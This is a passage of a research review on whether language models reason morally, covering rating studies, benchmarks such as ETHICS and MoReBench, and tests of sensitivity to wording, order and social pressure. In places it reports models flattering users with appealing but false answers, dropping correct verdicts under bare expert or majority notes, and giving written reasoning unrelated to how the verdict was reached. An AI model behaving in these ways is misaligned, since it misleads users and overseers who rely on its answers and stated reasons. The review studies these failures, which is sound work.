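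Participants compared two answers about the robbery. The student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man", whether or not he pulled the trigger. GPT-4 wrote that he threatened the man's life and violated his right to safety and autonomy, and that the stolen money would feed a cycle of addiction. GPT-4's answer is a more exact account of what is wrong with a robbery in which nobody fires a shot. Explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong is also one of the abilities on Hills's list. But GPT-4's answers were longer on average, and about 70 per cent of participants said that length or word choice helped them to identify the computer. A reply to the study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style.

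The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies by Danica Dillion and colleagues. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, slightly above those of other people. The second compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, a much higher standard than students on an introductory course. In this study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", Appiah's *New York Times* column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive words, which explained only part of the difference in ratings.

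The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that people reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer Appiah has thought about carefully and at length. He sees no reason to trust their average opinion over Appiah's. This is a fair objection to calling GPT-4o a better ethicist than Appiah, but it would be weaker if experts also preferred the model's advice.

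Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, did ask some experts. They chose 20 columns that appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have read Appiah's replies, and showed it one of his other replies so that it would write in a similar style. When people chose between the two pieces of advice without knowing who wrote them, they preferred GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts, scholars and clergy, preferred it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only eleven of them made this comparison, so their result is compatible with a clear preference for either author.

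Approval also depends on who readers think wrote the text. In a further experiment by Meincke's group, 73 per cent of people wanted human advice before they had seen any. Once people could read both pieces of advice, 53 per cent preferred the human's when the authors were named, and 46 per cent when they were not. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed a machine had made, whoever had really made them. People who dislike an argument may also decide for that reason that a machine wrote it.

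These studies make it hard to argue that language models can only recite rules, as Sam does, because the models also give reasons that readers find good. But training for approval makes high ratings likely whether or not a model understands the reasons it gives. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes a known side effect of this training, a tendency to give answers that appeal to the person asking even when the answers are false. Karl has a similar tendency. A reader who sees one answer to one question also can't tell whether the stated reason played any part in the verdict.

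### Matching human verdicts

Researchers can also collect human verdicts and count how often a machine's verdicts match them, instead of asking people to rate the machine's answers. Programs that predict moral verdicts are older than language models. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a single medical ethicist. She considered cases such as a patient who refuses treatment, scored how strongly each possible response engaged four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just), and said which response was right. The program then worked out a rule that reproduced all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. Anyone could read the rule, but it was the ethicist who had identified which duties were at stake.

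Researchers can describe a moral case to a language model in ordinary words. In the early 2020s Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a large collection of short scenarios for testing models, with verdicts from paid participants and others. They removed many items that a model could get right from stray words alone. Liwei Jiang and colleagues later trained Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, specifically to give moral verdicts. An analysis by Fraser and others found that Delphi's verdicts fitted liberal Western views, which put personal autonomy above community and religious purity. Delphi would probably have given the same verdict as Shweder's participants in Chicago, who saw nothing wrong with a widow eating fish. An examiner in Bhubaneswar would have marked that answer as a mistake, so accuracy on such a test partly measures whether the model learned from people like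 the examiner.

Psychologists can learn more by comparing a model's verdicts on different versions of a case, as they do with people. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments with GPT-4 and three other models. If a model's moral psychology matched ours, each change that affects people's answers should affect the model's about as much. GPT-4 came closest, but the match between models and people varied across experiments. Even when a model's answers correlated highly with people's, the effects tended to be larger than in people, partly because the model's answers varied less.

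To see why less variation has this result, suppose people rate a deliberate poisoning 6 out of 7 for wrongness on average and an accidental one 4, with a standard deviation of 2. The two averages are then one standard deviation apart. If a model gives the same averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, they are four standard deviations apart. Garcia and colleagues found much bigger exaggerations when they asked people and two older OpenAI models about published dilemmas like the switch and the push. People accepted impersonal sacrifices more readily than personal ones by 0.69 standard deviations. The difference was 12.11 for the newer model and 2.23 for the other. Garcia and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the newer model towards socially accepted answers.

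This is roughly what we would expect from Nina. If we asked her thirty times what people think about pushing a man off a bridge, she would report the majority view every time and never the minority view. But Ruth would also give the same answer thirty times, because she is one person with one opinion. Low variation shows that a model's repeated answers are a poor substitute for a sample of people, but it doesn't show whether the answers come from guessing or from understanding.

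Models also differ from each other. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models a thousand times each whether to divert the train and whether to push the man. GPT-4o said yes to the switch 41.5 per cent of the time and never said yes to the push. o1-mini said yes to the switch 99.2 per cent of the time and to the push 40.1 per cent of the time. Both models accepted the switch more often than the push, as people do, so a test that checked only which sacrifice a model prefers would find that both agree with us. It would miss that o1-mini often approved of pushing the man and GPT-4o never did.

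### What most evaluations measure

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated moral competence in language models. Researchers had published half of them in 2024 alone. The survey counted what each paper did:

| What the researchers did | Papers (of 69) |
| --- | --- |
| Asked the model for verdicts | 68 |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
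| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Tested how the model weighs the relevant features of a case | 23 |
| Judged whether a verdict was reasonable, whatever the reference answer | 10 |
| Tested whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 |

Sam can score well on the tests that produced the top three rows if his list is long enough. The lower rows are more likely to reveal a difference between him and Ruth, but they contain fewer papers. Reference answers are also a problem when thoughtful people disagree, as they do about sacrificial dilemmas, because a model can lose marks for a defensible verdict if most of the volunteers preferred another.

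Almost all the papers also tested the model with short stories that mention little except what matters morally, so it had little need to pick out the relevant details itself. Snoswell's group calls this practice moral packaging. The lack of other detail is also why such stories may underrate Julie. By the survey's count, only one paper made the model find the relevant details in a stream of ordinary information.

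Some newer tests do score the reasoning. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) is designed to separate coherent moral reasoning from surface compliance. Experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to the test's 1,000 scenarios, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Lab, the research group to which Kilov and Lazar belong. Models scored 77.5 per cent on the criteria about avoiding harm and 41.5 per cent on those about logical reasoning. A model can evidently write something inoffensive without arguing well for it. A high score for reasoning would be harder to interpret, because a model can learn to write good arguments the same way it learns to write good verdicts.

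### Tests that a model may have read

Haas, Joshua May and their colleagues, who published a plan for testing moral competence in *Nature* in 2026, give another reason to distrust good scores. As UAB Reporter explains, the training text contains the questions that psychologists and philosophers have devised, along with commentary on the answers. A language model was probably trained on thousands of discussions of Heinz and the drug, many of which explain which reasons count as advanced, while a person who takes Kohlberg's interview usually hasn't read a textbook on Kohlberg. The model therefore has examples for nearly every question the examiner is likely to ask, which makes the facsimile problem worse than it would be for a human imitator.

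Suppose a model that understands harm gets 90 per cent of questions right, published or new, while an imitator gets 85 per cent of published questions right but only 50 per cent of new ones. If we think beforehand that a model is equally likely to be either, a correct answer to a published question raises the chance that it understands from 50 to 51 per cent (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85)). A correct answer to a new question raises it to 64 per cent (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50)). If the answers are independent, even ten correct answers to published questions raise the chance slightly less than one correct answer to a new question.

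For example, GPT-4's P scores on the Defining Issues Test are comparable to those of graduate students, according to MINT Lab's overview. When a student ranks human rights above fear of punishment, a psychologist can infer something about how she thinks, because few students know how the test works. But researchers have published explanations of which considerations earn a high score since the 1970s. GPT-4 could get the same score by using those explanations as an answer key.

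Moral tests designed for people also rely on patterns that may not exist in models. People who say on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that harm matters a great deal tend to judge harmful acts in short stories more severely. In a study by José Luiz Nunes and colleagues, summarised by MINT Lab, people's answers to the questionnaire explained 17 to 38 per cent of the variation in their judgments of the stories. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the figure was 1 to 10 per cent, although each model answered consistently within each test. Psychologists therefore can't assume that a questionnaire score means the same for a model as for a person, and they have to establish the test's construct validity again for models.

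The moral/conventional task has the same weakness, because a model that has absorbed the textbooks can answer it from memory. Aharoni and colleagues took their ten acts from research on that task, but they asked GPT-4 only why each act was or wasn't wrong. They didn't ask whether the robbery would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it, so their study can't show whether GPT-4 separates moral rules from conventions as Turiel's four-year-olds do. Adding the question would not have helped much, because textbooks state explicitly that hitting is still wrong if the teacher permits it and that chewing gum is not.

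A fairer version would use acts that nobody has written about. It could be set in a town where people store their body heat for the winter in small glass jars, which they always carry in the left hand. One boy opens another boy's jar, and a girl carries hers in her right hand. The mayor then announces that both acts are allowed. The model would have to work out that the second boy will still be cold. An imitator that had learned the general lesson that permission doesn't excuse injury could still pass, but that lesson is a good part of what the task is meant to detect.

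There is some direct evidence that language models do worse with unfamiliar material. Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments, which MINT Lab's overview summarises. With stories from published collections, language models generally did better than people without training in ethics, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of the test's five measures. With new stories that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words, several models did significantly worse than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, became much worse at identifying the relevant facts.

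The models may have done worse on the new stories because they had memorised the published ones, or because the new stories were also cluttered. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the models on new stories without clutter and published stories with it. The models in both experiments are also several generations old, and newer ones may cope better with clutter.

### Could good prediction require understanding?

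Levy objected that the forced-choice study asked prisoners what normal people think, and so tested their knowledge of how people talk about morality. The first stage of a language model's training consists of much the same task, repeated millions of times. For example, the model has to predict the next word after "He hit her because he was bored, and everyone agreed that this was", and the best prediction depends on what people would agree about the act. The prisoners also had their own opinions, which they could have given instead, but after this stage of training it isn't clear that a model has any view apart from its predictions.

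But Levy's complaint doesn't show that a good predictor lacks understanding. Suppose people's verdicts on a blow depend on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it hurt, whether the other person had agreed to it and whether that person struck first. There are 1,024 combinations of ten facts and over a million of twenty, and nobody has written about them all. A model that correctly predicts verdicts on combinations that weren't in its training data can't be looking them up, so it must have learned something about how pain, consent and the rest affect the verdict. If it can also explain the verdict and revise it when the facts change, it has most of the abilities on Hills's list. On this view, being trained to predict doesn't count against the model's understanding any more than learning partly from a wish for her parents' approval counts against Ruth's.

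The weak step in this argument is the claim that the model must have learned about pain and consent in particular. A model trained to predict text will use any cue that improves its predictions. Stories about unjustified violence tend to contain words like "innocent" and "helpless", and a model that relies on these words will do well only on stories that contain them. MINT Lab's overview describes a study in which models had to judge when it is acceptable to break a rule. They relied heavily on the literal rule and on single words, and paid too little attention to the rule's purpose. Those were early models, and larger ones have more capacity to learn both the real pattern and shortcuts.

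The two sides expect different mistakes. If a model has only a facsimile of moral reasoning, its accuracy should fall as cases become less like its training text, and its mistakes should depend on the wording. It might condemn a harmless act in a story full of violent language and fail to condemn a cruel one described in neutral language. If prediction has led the model to learn what people respond to, it should stay accurate in unfamiliar cases and go wrong mainly where people also hesitate or where the consequences are hard to work out. Both sides expect good answers about hitting in the playground, so those answers can't decide between them.

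The newspaper columns are modest evidence for the second view, because readers valued GPT-4's advice on letters that were not in its training data. But a new letter to Appiah usually concerns a familiar problem, such as a will or a friend's secret, and the model had been trained on many older letters. The cluttered stories are modest evidence for the first view. A model could also understand some harms and not others, just as a prisoner who is seldom afraid may understand the harm of a broken bone better than the harm of a threat.

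Even perfect prediction wouldn't guarantee one of Hills's conditions, that the person accepts that the act is wrong. Levy's amoralist, for example, could predict perfectly without accepting this. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who tested GPT-4 on the newspaper columns, told Scientific American that he could ask a language model to argue in the style of Appiah, Mother Teresa or Barack Obama. Ruth could do impressions too, if she had read enough, but she would still have her own opinion when she stopped. A model's usual voice is also one that its developers trained it to use, so its answers alone can't show whether that voice is more than another impression.

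## Do language models' verdicts depend on the features that make an act harmful?

The raised-fist picture and the boxing lesson differ in whether the smaller boy has agreed to be hit, so an agent whose verdict depends on consent should judge them differently. The day of the week on which the punch lands should not affect the verdict. With enough pairs that differ in a relevant feature, and enough that differ only in an irrelevant one, an examiner can find out what a language model's verdicts depend on without trusting the reasons it gives.

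### Scoring pairs of cases

The examiner writes a short story and asks the model whether the act in it was wrong. She then changes one detail and asks again in a fresh conversation, so the first answer can't influence the second. Half of her changes matter morally. For example, a woman who puts powder in her friend's coffee now knows it is poison, or a boy who slams a door no longer traps anyone's fingers. The other changes are morally irrelevant, such as moving the story to another weekday or listing "not wrong" before "wrong" in the question.

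Suppose she has 50 pairs of each kind and tests three models. A model's score is the proportion of relevant changes that move its verdict, minus the proportion of irrelevant changes that do:

| Model | Moves on relevant changes | Moves on irrelevant changes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| B | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| C | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |

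Model C always answers "wrong", so it would get full marks on a standard list of harmful acts, such as theft, poisoning and unprovoked hitting, where "wrong" is always the right answer. Models A and B could also get full marks, as long as the list uses wording that suits B.

The relevant pairs alone wouldn't separate A from B. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a verdict can change even when the story hasn't, and a model that answered at random would change its verdict on about half the pairs of either kind. Subtracting the proportion of irrelevant pairs on which the verdict changes corrects for this, but the random model then scores about 0, the same as C, which never changes its verdict. The examiner should therefore report both proportions, as with the difference score for the moral/conventional task. She should also check that the verdicts change in the right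 direction, since a model could condemn the boxing lesson and excuse the unprovoked punch. With only 50 pairs of each kind, the margin of error is about 0.14 either side of A's score and 0.17 either side of B's, so B may be no better than a model that answers at random.

A high score would rule out Sam's list of rules and a model that responds to the layout of the question. It wouldn't rule out Nina, who knows that people think consent can excuse a punch and the weekday doesn't matter, so the facsimile problem remains.

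### The tests that Haas and colleagues propose

Writing in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, May and seven others want researchers to build both adversarial and confirmatory tests. Adversarial tests are designed to expose a model's failures, and confirmatory tests to find positive evidence that it responds to the right considerations.

According to UAB Reporter, the adversarial questions should be new to the models and shouldn't be answerable just by guessing what we want to hear. The example in the *Nature* paper involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. In a simpler hypothetical case of the same type, a man can't have children, so his father donates sperm and the man's wife has a baby. The man is now the baby's legal father and its half-brother by blood. The family tree looks like the result of incest, but nobody has slept with a relative, and the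 baby's genetic parents are unrelated. There may be other objections to the arrangement, such as what to tell the child, but a model that condemns the arrangement as incest has reacted to its resemblance to incest.

The examiner can make a relevant pair from this case by changing whether the wife knew who the donor was, and an irrelevant pair by changing the season in which the baby is born. Haas and colleagues suggest substituting a range of relevant and irrelevant details into each question. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the season doesn't affect whether a lie is acceptable. If a story about a punch has two versions each of consent, intention, injury, weekday and glove colour, the examiner has 2⁵ = 32 stories. She can then check whether the model treats the features as connected, for instance by giving less weight to a bruise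 when the bruised boy had agreed to box.

They also want examiners to vary the form of the question, because of what they call model brittleness. In one case they describe, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether the format was a brief written reply or multiple choice.

None of this helps with what they call the problem of pluralism. Morality varies between cultures and between areas of life, so people may disagree about which changes are relevant. Participants in Bhubaneswar thought it seriously wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death, so for them, moving the meal to another month is a relevant change. For participants in Chicago, it only changed the date. A model that changed its verdict when the meal was moved would therefore be marked right or wrong depending on which group's view the examiner shared.

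The examiner can remove some of this disagreement by stating in the story that the family thinks the meal will keep the father's soul from salvation. That won't help when two cultures agree about an act's effects but weigh them differently. Haas and colleagues suggest that the answer may be a global effort to develop separate tests for different cultures. They also think that a model with users all over the world should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments. This makes scoring harder, because the examiner has to distinguish a model that adapts to its user from one that gives inconsistent answers.

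### Order, labels and wording

Researchers have studied irrelevant changes much more than relevant ones. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, by Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg, uses stories about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The model has to choose who dies, for example two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on a red signal, or a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. Takemoto had already put thousands of these choices to language models and reported that most models, like most people, preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

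Oh and Demberg reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2, a small model from Meta, and then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed, and it nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer. This pattern looked like moral values only because Takemoto's stories were unbalanced. In about three-quarters of the choices between people and pets, the first option spared the pets, so a model that always picked the second option would seem to favor people.

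They then balanced the stories and tested four models with 16 versions of each question. The versions differed in the labels, the order of the options, the punctuation between sections and other details that leave the choice itself unchanged:

| Model | Average change in answers, keeping the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Same answer to all 16 versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 48% | 0% |
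| Mistral (7B) | 20% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 34% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 16% | 12.61% |

The number in brackets is the model's size in billions of adjustable values. Giving the same answer 16 times is a hard standard, because someone who changed one answer in twenty with each new wording would meet it for only about 46 per cent of the choices (0.95¹⁵). Even the largest model fell well short of 46 per cent. Oh and Demberg didn't test people on the 16 versions, but they cite research in which typing errors, which are known not to change people's answers to survey questions, changed models' answers.

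A model may also change its answer because it has no preference. Having no preference between an elderly man and an elderly woman is reasonable, and someone forced to choose may take the first option. In many of the unusable answers, the model declined to choose on the grounds that both options involved deaths. Oh and Demberg considered this a good response in principle, but had to exclude it from their calculations.

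Indifference explains only some of the changes. The largest model was most consistent about saving more lives and saving people before pets, where there is more reason to have a preference. But Llama 3 gave inconsistent answers to 45 per cent of the choices between saving more people and saving fewer. When one option killed pedestrians and the other spared everybody, the models were highly accurate in all the wordings. Their verdicts therefore did depend on harm when only one option caused it, but the layout had more influence when both did.

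*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) reports that language models show stronger versions of biases that people have. Kim and Flanigan (2026) mention two of these biases when they summarise the paper in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. One is omission bias, a preference for harm that results from doing nothing over harm that results from acting. The other is that rewording a yes-or-no question can reverse a model's decision.

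Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague is stealing painkillers. An examiner can ask, "Should she report him?" or "Should she keep quiet about it?" A model that leans towards "no" will say no to both, so its advice depends on how the question is worded, which is plainly a mistake. Omission bias is harder to judge. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so an examiner who treats the difference between acting and not acting as irrelevant has taken a side in that dispute.

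Real-life stories also contain morally irrelevant details. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Shaw and others in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. An examiner could test for this by adding to the story of a stolen pencil that somebody in the next street has just lost her dog. If the model then judges the theft more harshly, it has responded to the sadness of the story rather than to anything the thief did.

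### Giving way to experts and majorities

Kim and Flanigan's own experiment tested the effect of a different irrelevant detail, a note about what other people think. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3, 2,000 moral questions from the ETHICS collection and 1,000 factual ones, each with two possible answers. In some versions, a note above the question said, without giving reasons, that leading experts or a large majority of respondents had chosen one of the answers.

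If a teacher's permission can't make hitting right, an expert's bare word shouldn't either. But some notes recommended the correct answer, and a model that never changed its mind would be stubborn. Kim and Flanigan therefore compared two rates. The harmful rate is how often a model abandoned a correct answer because the note recommended the wrong one, and the beneficial rate is how often it abandoned a wrong answer because the note recommended the correct one. A model that checks the note against what it already knows should have a higher beneficial rate. These are the averages for the strongest notes:

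| Questions | Harmful rate | Beneficial rate | Average ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

The last column gives the ratio of beneficial rate to harmful rate, calculated for each model and then averaged across the nine. More capable models had higher ratios on factual questions, but all nine had ratios close to 1 on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure whether or not it improves their answers.

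The moral half of this comparison has a serious problem. Before they saw any note, the models chose the benchmark's answer to 50.3 per cent of the moral questions, about as often as they would by random guessing. Both rates cover cases where the note opposes the model's first answer, and they differ only in whether that answer was correct. If the first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, we should expect the two rates to be about equal, however good the model is at judging advice.

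It is also hard to believe that GPT-4o has no ability to judge short everyday cases. On about two-thirds of the moral questions, at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer, yet the figures for these questions imply that only 51 per cent of the first answers matched the benchmark. Models from four families therefore often agreed on answers that differed from the benchmark's. They may all have favoured the same option for reasons unrelated to the story, or there may have been a mistake in converting the scenarios into two-option questions. Either way, the ratio of 1.04 can't show that models are insensitive to the direction of moral pressure.

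In the experiment, a note that gave no reasons often changed a moral verdict. GPT-4o abandoned 13 per cent of its correct answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68 per cent. Asking the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning first raised the rate on average, and GPT-4o's rose to 34 per cent. When Kim and Flanigan instead told the models not to follow other people's opinions without evidence, both models' rates fell by more than half. Karl might respond to such an instruction in the same way, because ignoring other people would now please the teacher.

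An examiner can't assume that the reasons a model writes before its verdict produced that verdict. A language model sorted 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model had followed a misleading note. On factual questions, about a third of the reasoning reached the correct conclusion, but the model then gave the other answer. On moral questions, this happened in 16 per cent of cases, and in another 82 per cent the reasoning supported the note's answer. One model argued that staying up late to help a boss is morally acceptable because people commonly accept it. Someone who read only that argument would take it for the model's reason, but the model had reached the opposite verdict before it saw the note. The doubts about the benchmark apply here too, since the classification treats the benchmark's answers as correct.

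### Do the verdicts form a ranking?

A model that weighs harms against each other should be able to rank them. Suppose it rates wounding a bystander as worse than betraying a friend, betraying a friend as worse than defiling a temple, and defiling a temple as worse than wounding a bystander. Even if each answer comes with a persuasive reason, no ranking of the three acts fits all three answers. Mathematicians call preferences transitive if they never form a cycle like this.

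Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models between January and April 2026 for transitivity. They used one-sentence stories about violations of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, the model chose the worse violation. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with the two stories in either order, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in total. They read off the probability the model gave to each answer, so they didn't need to ask the same question many times.

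They applied three standards:

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | The likelier answers fit a single ranking | 36 of 60 |
| Strict | They fit a single ranking, and each has a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Mixed | The probabilities could come from switching between several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The mixed standard matters because of pluralism. A model that serves many kinds of people might reasonably use different rankings on different occasions. But mixing rankings cannot produce every set of probabilities. If a model always judges wounding worse than betrayal, and betrayal worse than defiling, then every ranking it uses puts wounding above defiling. If it judges wounding worse than defiling only half the time, no mixture of rankings can account for its answers.

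Wasson and colleagues describe the structure they found as partial and unstable, and say that only GPT-5.2 came close to what a test of moral competence would require. It met the weak standard in ten of its 12 sets and the strict standard in six. Their summary is fair, but the weak standard is harder to meet than it sounds. A model that chose at random in each of the 21 pairs would produce one of 2²¹ = 2,097,152 equally likely patterns of answers, of which only 7! = 5,040 fit a ranking. It would meet the weak standard about once in 416 attempts, while these models met it in three sets out of five.

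The results for order are more damaging, because which story comes first has no moral significance. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the way in which the answers failed to form one. Some of these changes may be trivial, since a swap between two neighbouring principles counts as a change, but others are not. In one set, xAI's model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations with the stories in one order and as the second least bad with the order reversed. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but it gave consistent results in only three of its six comparisons.

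Averaging hides the differences between sets. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models produced nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had also put those two at the top and bottom. But for three of the four models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets, and Wasson and colleagues call it an artefact.

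That goes a little too far, because averaging over both orders is the usual way to cancel a bias towards the first or second option. Physical harm also placed first or second in 28 of the 36 separate rankings, so the models do seem to have some tendency to treat it as especially bad. But in every set, human raters had judged the story about physical harm to be more severe than the one about disloyalty. The models may have been responding, reasonably, to how bad the particular acts were, so the averages don't show how they rank the principles.

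Wasson and colleagues cite research in which people's moral judgments also shifted with the order of the scenarios, and they say it is still unclear whether the effect is larger in language models. In the earlier study, people's moral choices were transitive once the researchers allowed for ordinary variation. But the results for people and models aren't quite comparable, because researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated answers.

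A perfectly transitive ranking wouldn't prove moral competence either. A model that always picked the longer story would produce one, as long as each story kept the same wording and no two were equally long. Transitivity is a minimum requirement, and a model can meet it even if its choices don't depend on what happens in the stories.

### Finding what matters

In all of these tests, the examiner has already chosen the details of the story. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models could find the relevant ones unaided, and how strong their evidence is depends on how they measured this. Six models and 22 members of the public answered the same five questions about each story. Hundreds of other people then compared the answers two at a time, rather than grading them against a list, and said which was better at, for example, identifying the morally important features.

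With the new, cluttered stories, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying those features. The other three, including GPT-4o, did about as well as the public. The largest gap was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a coefficient of −0.35, which means the judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41 per cent of the time (50 per cent would be a tie). With the published stories, GPT-4o did better than the public on the same question, with a coefficient of 0.33, so the judges would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. No model did significantly worse than people at giving reasons for the features it had found or at reaching a conclusion.

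The human answers were also better than typical. Four to six people answered each published story. Kilov's group kept only the best human answer, choosing the most extensive and persuasive one if several were adequate, but used each model's first answer. It is fairer to say that in the second experiment, several models did worse than the best of a small group of people.

For the new stories, Kilov and colleagues also recruited professional moral philosophers, and again selected the best answers. The judges rated these no higher than the public's. Perhaps philosophers are no better than other people at seeing what matters in an everyday conflict, or perhaps the judges, who were also members of the public, didn't recognise what was good about the philosophers' answers. If they didn't, they may also have missed what was good or bad about the models' answers. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge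 that differences in style could also have affected the ratings.

### Are the tests of reasoning too strict?

MoReBench, the test by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, replaces these comparisons with a checklist of criteria from experts. Another language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Strong models typically score between 60 and 75 per cent. Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked with Kilov on the sceptical study, argue that these scores make models look worse than they are.

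Zhu and Lazar point out that the experts and the models had different tasks. The experts listed everything that a good answer might mention, while the models wrote an essay and lost marks for whatever they left out. A sensible essay leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists as well, and measured how much of the experts' lists they covered:

| Model | Share of the experts' points in its checklist | Score for its essay |
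| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

They also found that many of the experts' criteria were unnecessarily hard to meet. Some combined two points or required the answer to make a point in a particular way, although MoReBench's instructions told the experts to avoid this. GPT-5.4 and another model rewrote the 44 per cent of criteria that seemed too specific. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

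This is a good argument against reading the original scores as a measure of how badly models reason. No person has written essays for the same checklist, so nobody knows whether 70 per cent is better or worse than a thoughtful person would manage. But the new results have a problem too, because small models also score highly. Llama 3.2, a tiny model by current standards, covered 81 per cent of the experts' points. After the rewriting, the small Gemma 3 scored 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. It seems much more likely that the revised test mostly measures whether an answer mentions the usual considerations than that very small models reason about morality nearly as well as the largest ones. A checklist may also be easy to cover with points general enough to suit almost any dilemma.

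Zhu and Lazar also report that 2.26 times as many points appeared only in the models' checklists as only in the experts'. Many of the models' extra points are advice about how to think, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Without the points they class as practical wisdom or framing, the ratio falls to about 1.6. On consequences, harm and benefit, the numbers were almost equal, with 917 points made only by the experts and 878 only by the models. The experts more often mentioned effects specific to the case, such as those on someone's career, while the models more often mentioned deception and humiliation.

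So models appear to know the considerations that bear on harm about as well as the experts who wrote the test. This doesn't conflict with the results for order and pressure, because we can't tell from a checklist whether a consideration affects the verdict. A model may list physical injury as the first consideration and still rank it near the bottom when the order of the stories is swapped. Nina could also write an excellent checklist. Zhu and Lazar accept much of this. They say their results concern structured dilemmas, and that a model could do well on these but fail in messier situations or give its verdicts for the wrong sort of reasons.

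### Which failures remain in 2026 models

Much of the evidence against language models comes from systems that developers have since replaced. Oh and Demberg tested their 16 wordings on models from 2023 and 2024, Kim and Flanigan tested nothing newer than GPT-4o and Qwen3, and Kilov's group used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models from the same period. We can't assume that a current model would answer no to both questions about the nurse, or miss the same facts in a cluttered story.

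The evidence in newer models is strongest for the effect of order, because Wasson and colleagues found it in all five models they tested, including GPT-5.2. However, they had to switch off the models' ability to reason before answering, which newer models often use for hard questions. Reasoning might reduce the effect, but it might not, since a sentence or two of reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to be swayed by a misleading note, and a smaller trial with no limit on the length of the reasoning found an even larger effect. The 2026 study of irrelevant emotional details suggests that distraction is still a problem, though a shift of 30 per cent is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for people.

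Wording, order and inaction affect people's verdicts too, so a model shouldn't be expected to ignore every irrelevant change. If people changed their verdicts on 5 of the examiner's 50 irrelevant pairs, a model that did the same would be no worse than they are. The examiner needs to know whether irrelevant changes alter the model's verdicts much more often than people's, and whether relevant changes alter its verdicts much more often than irrelevant ones do. A model could respond strongly to consent and still be swayed by the order of the options, so both kinds of change have to be tested on the same model. None of these studies did that with a 2026 model. The closest is the work by Almeida's group on GPT-4, a much older model. To find out whether a current model is closer to A or to B, an examiner would have to give the same new pairs to people and to the model, with its reasoning switched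 on.

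## Do language models act on their own moral verdicts?

A model could judge all of the examiner's pairs correctly and still not act on those judgments when given a task. Researchers can more easily check whether a moral test predicts behavior in models than in prisoners, because they can give a model both the test and the task in the same afternoon.

### Questionnaires and later advice

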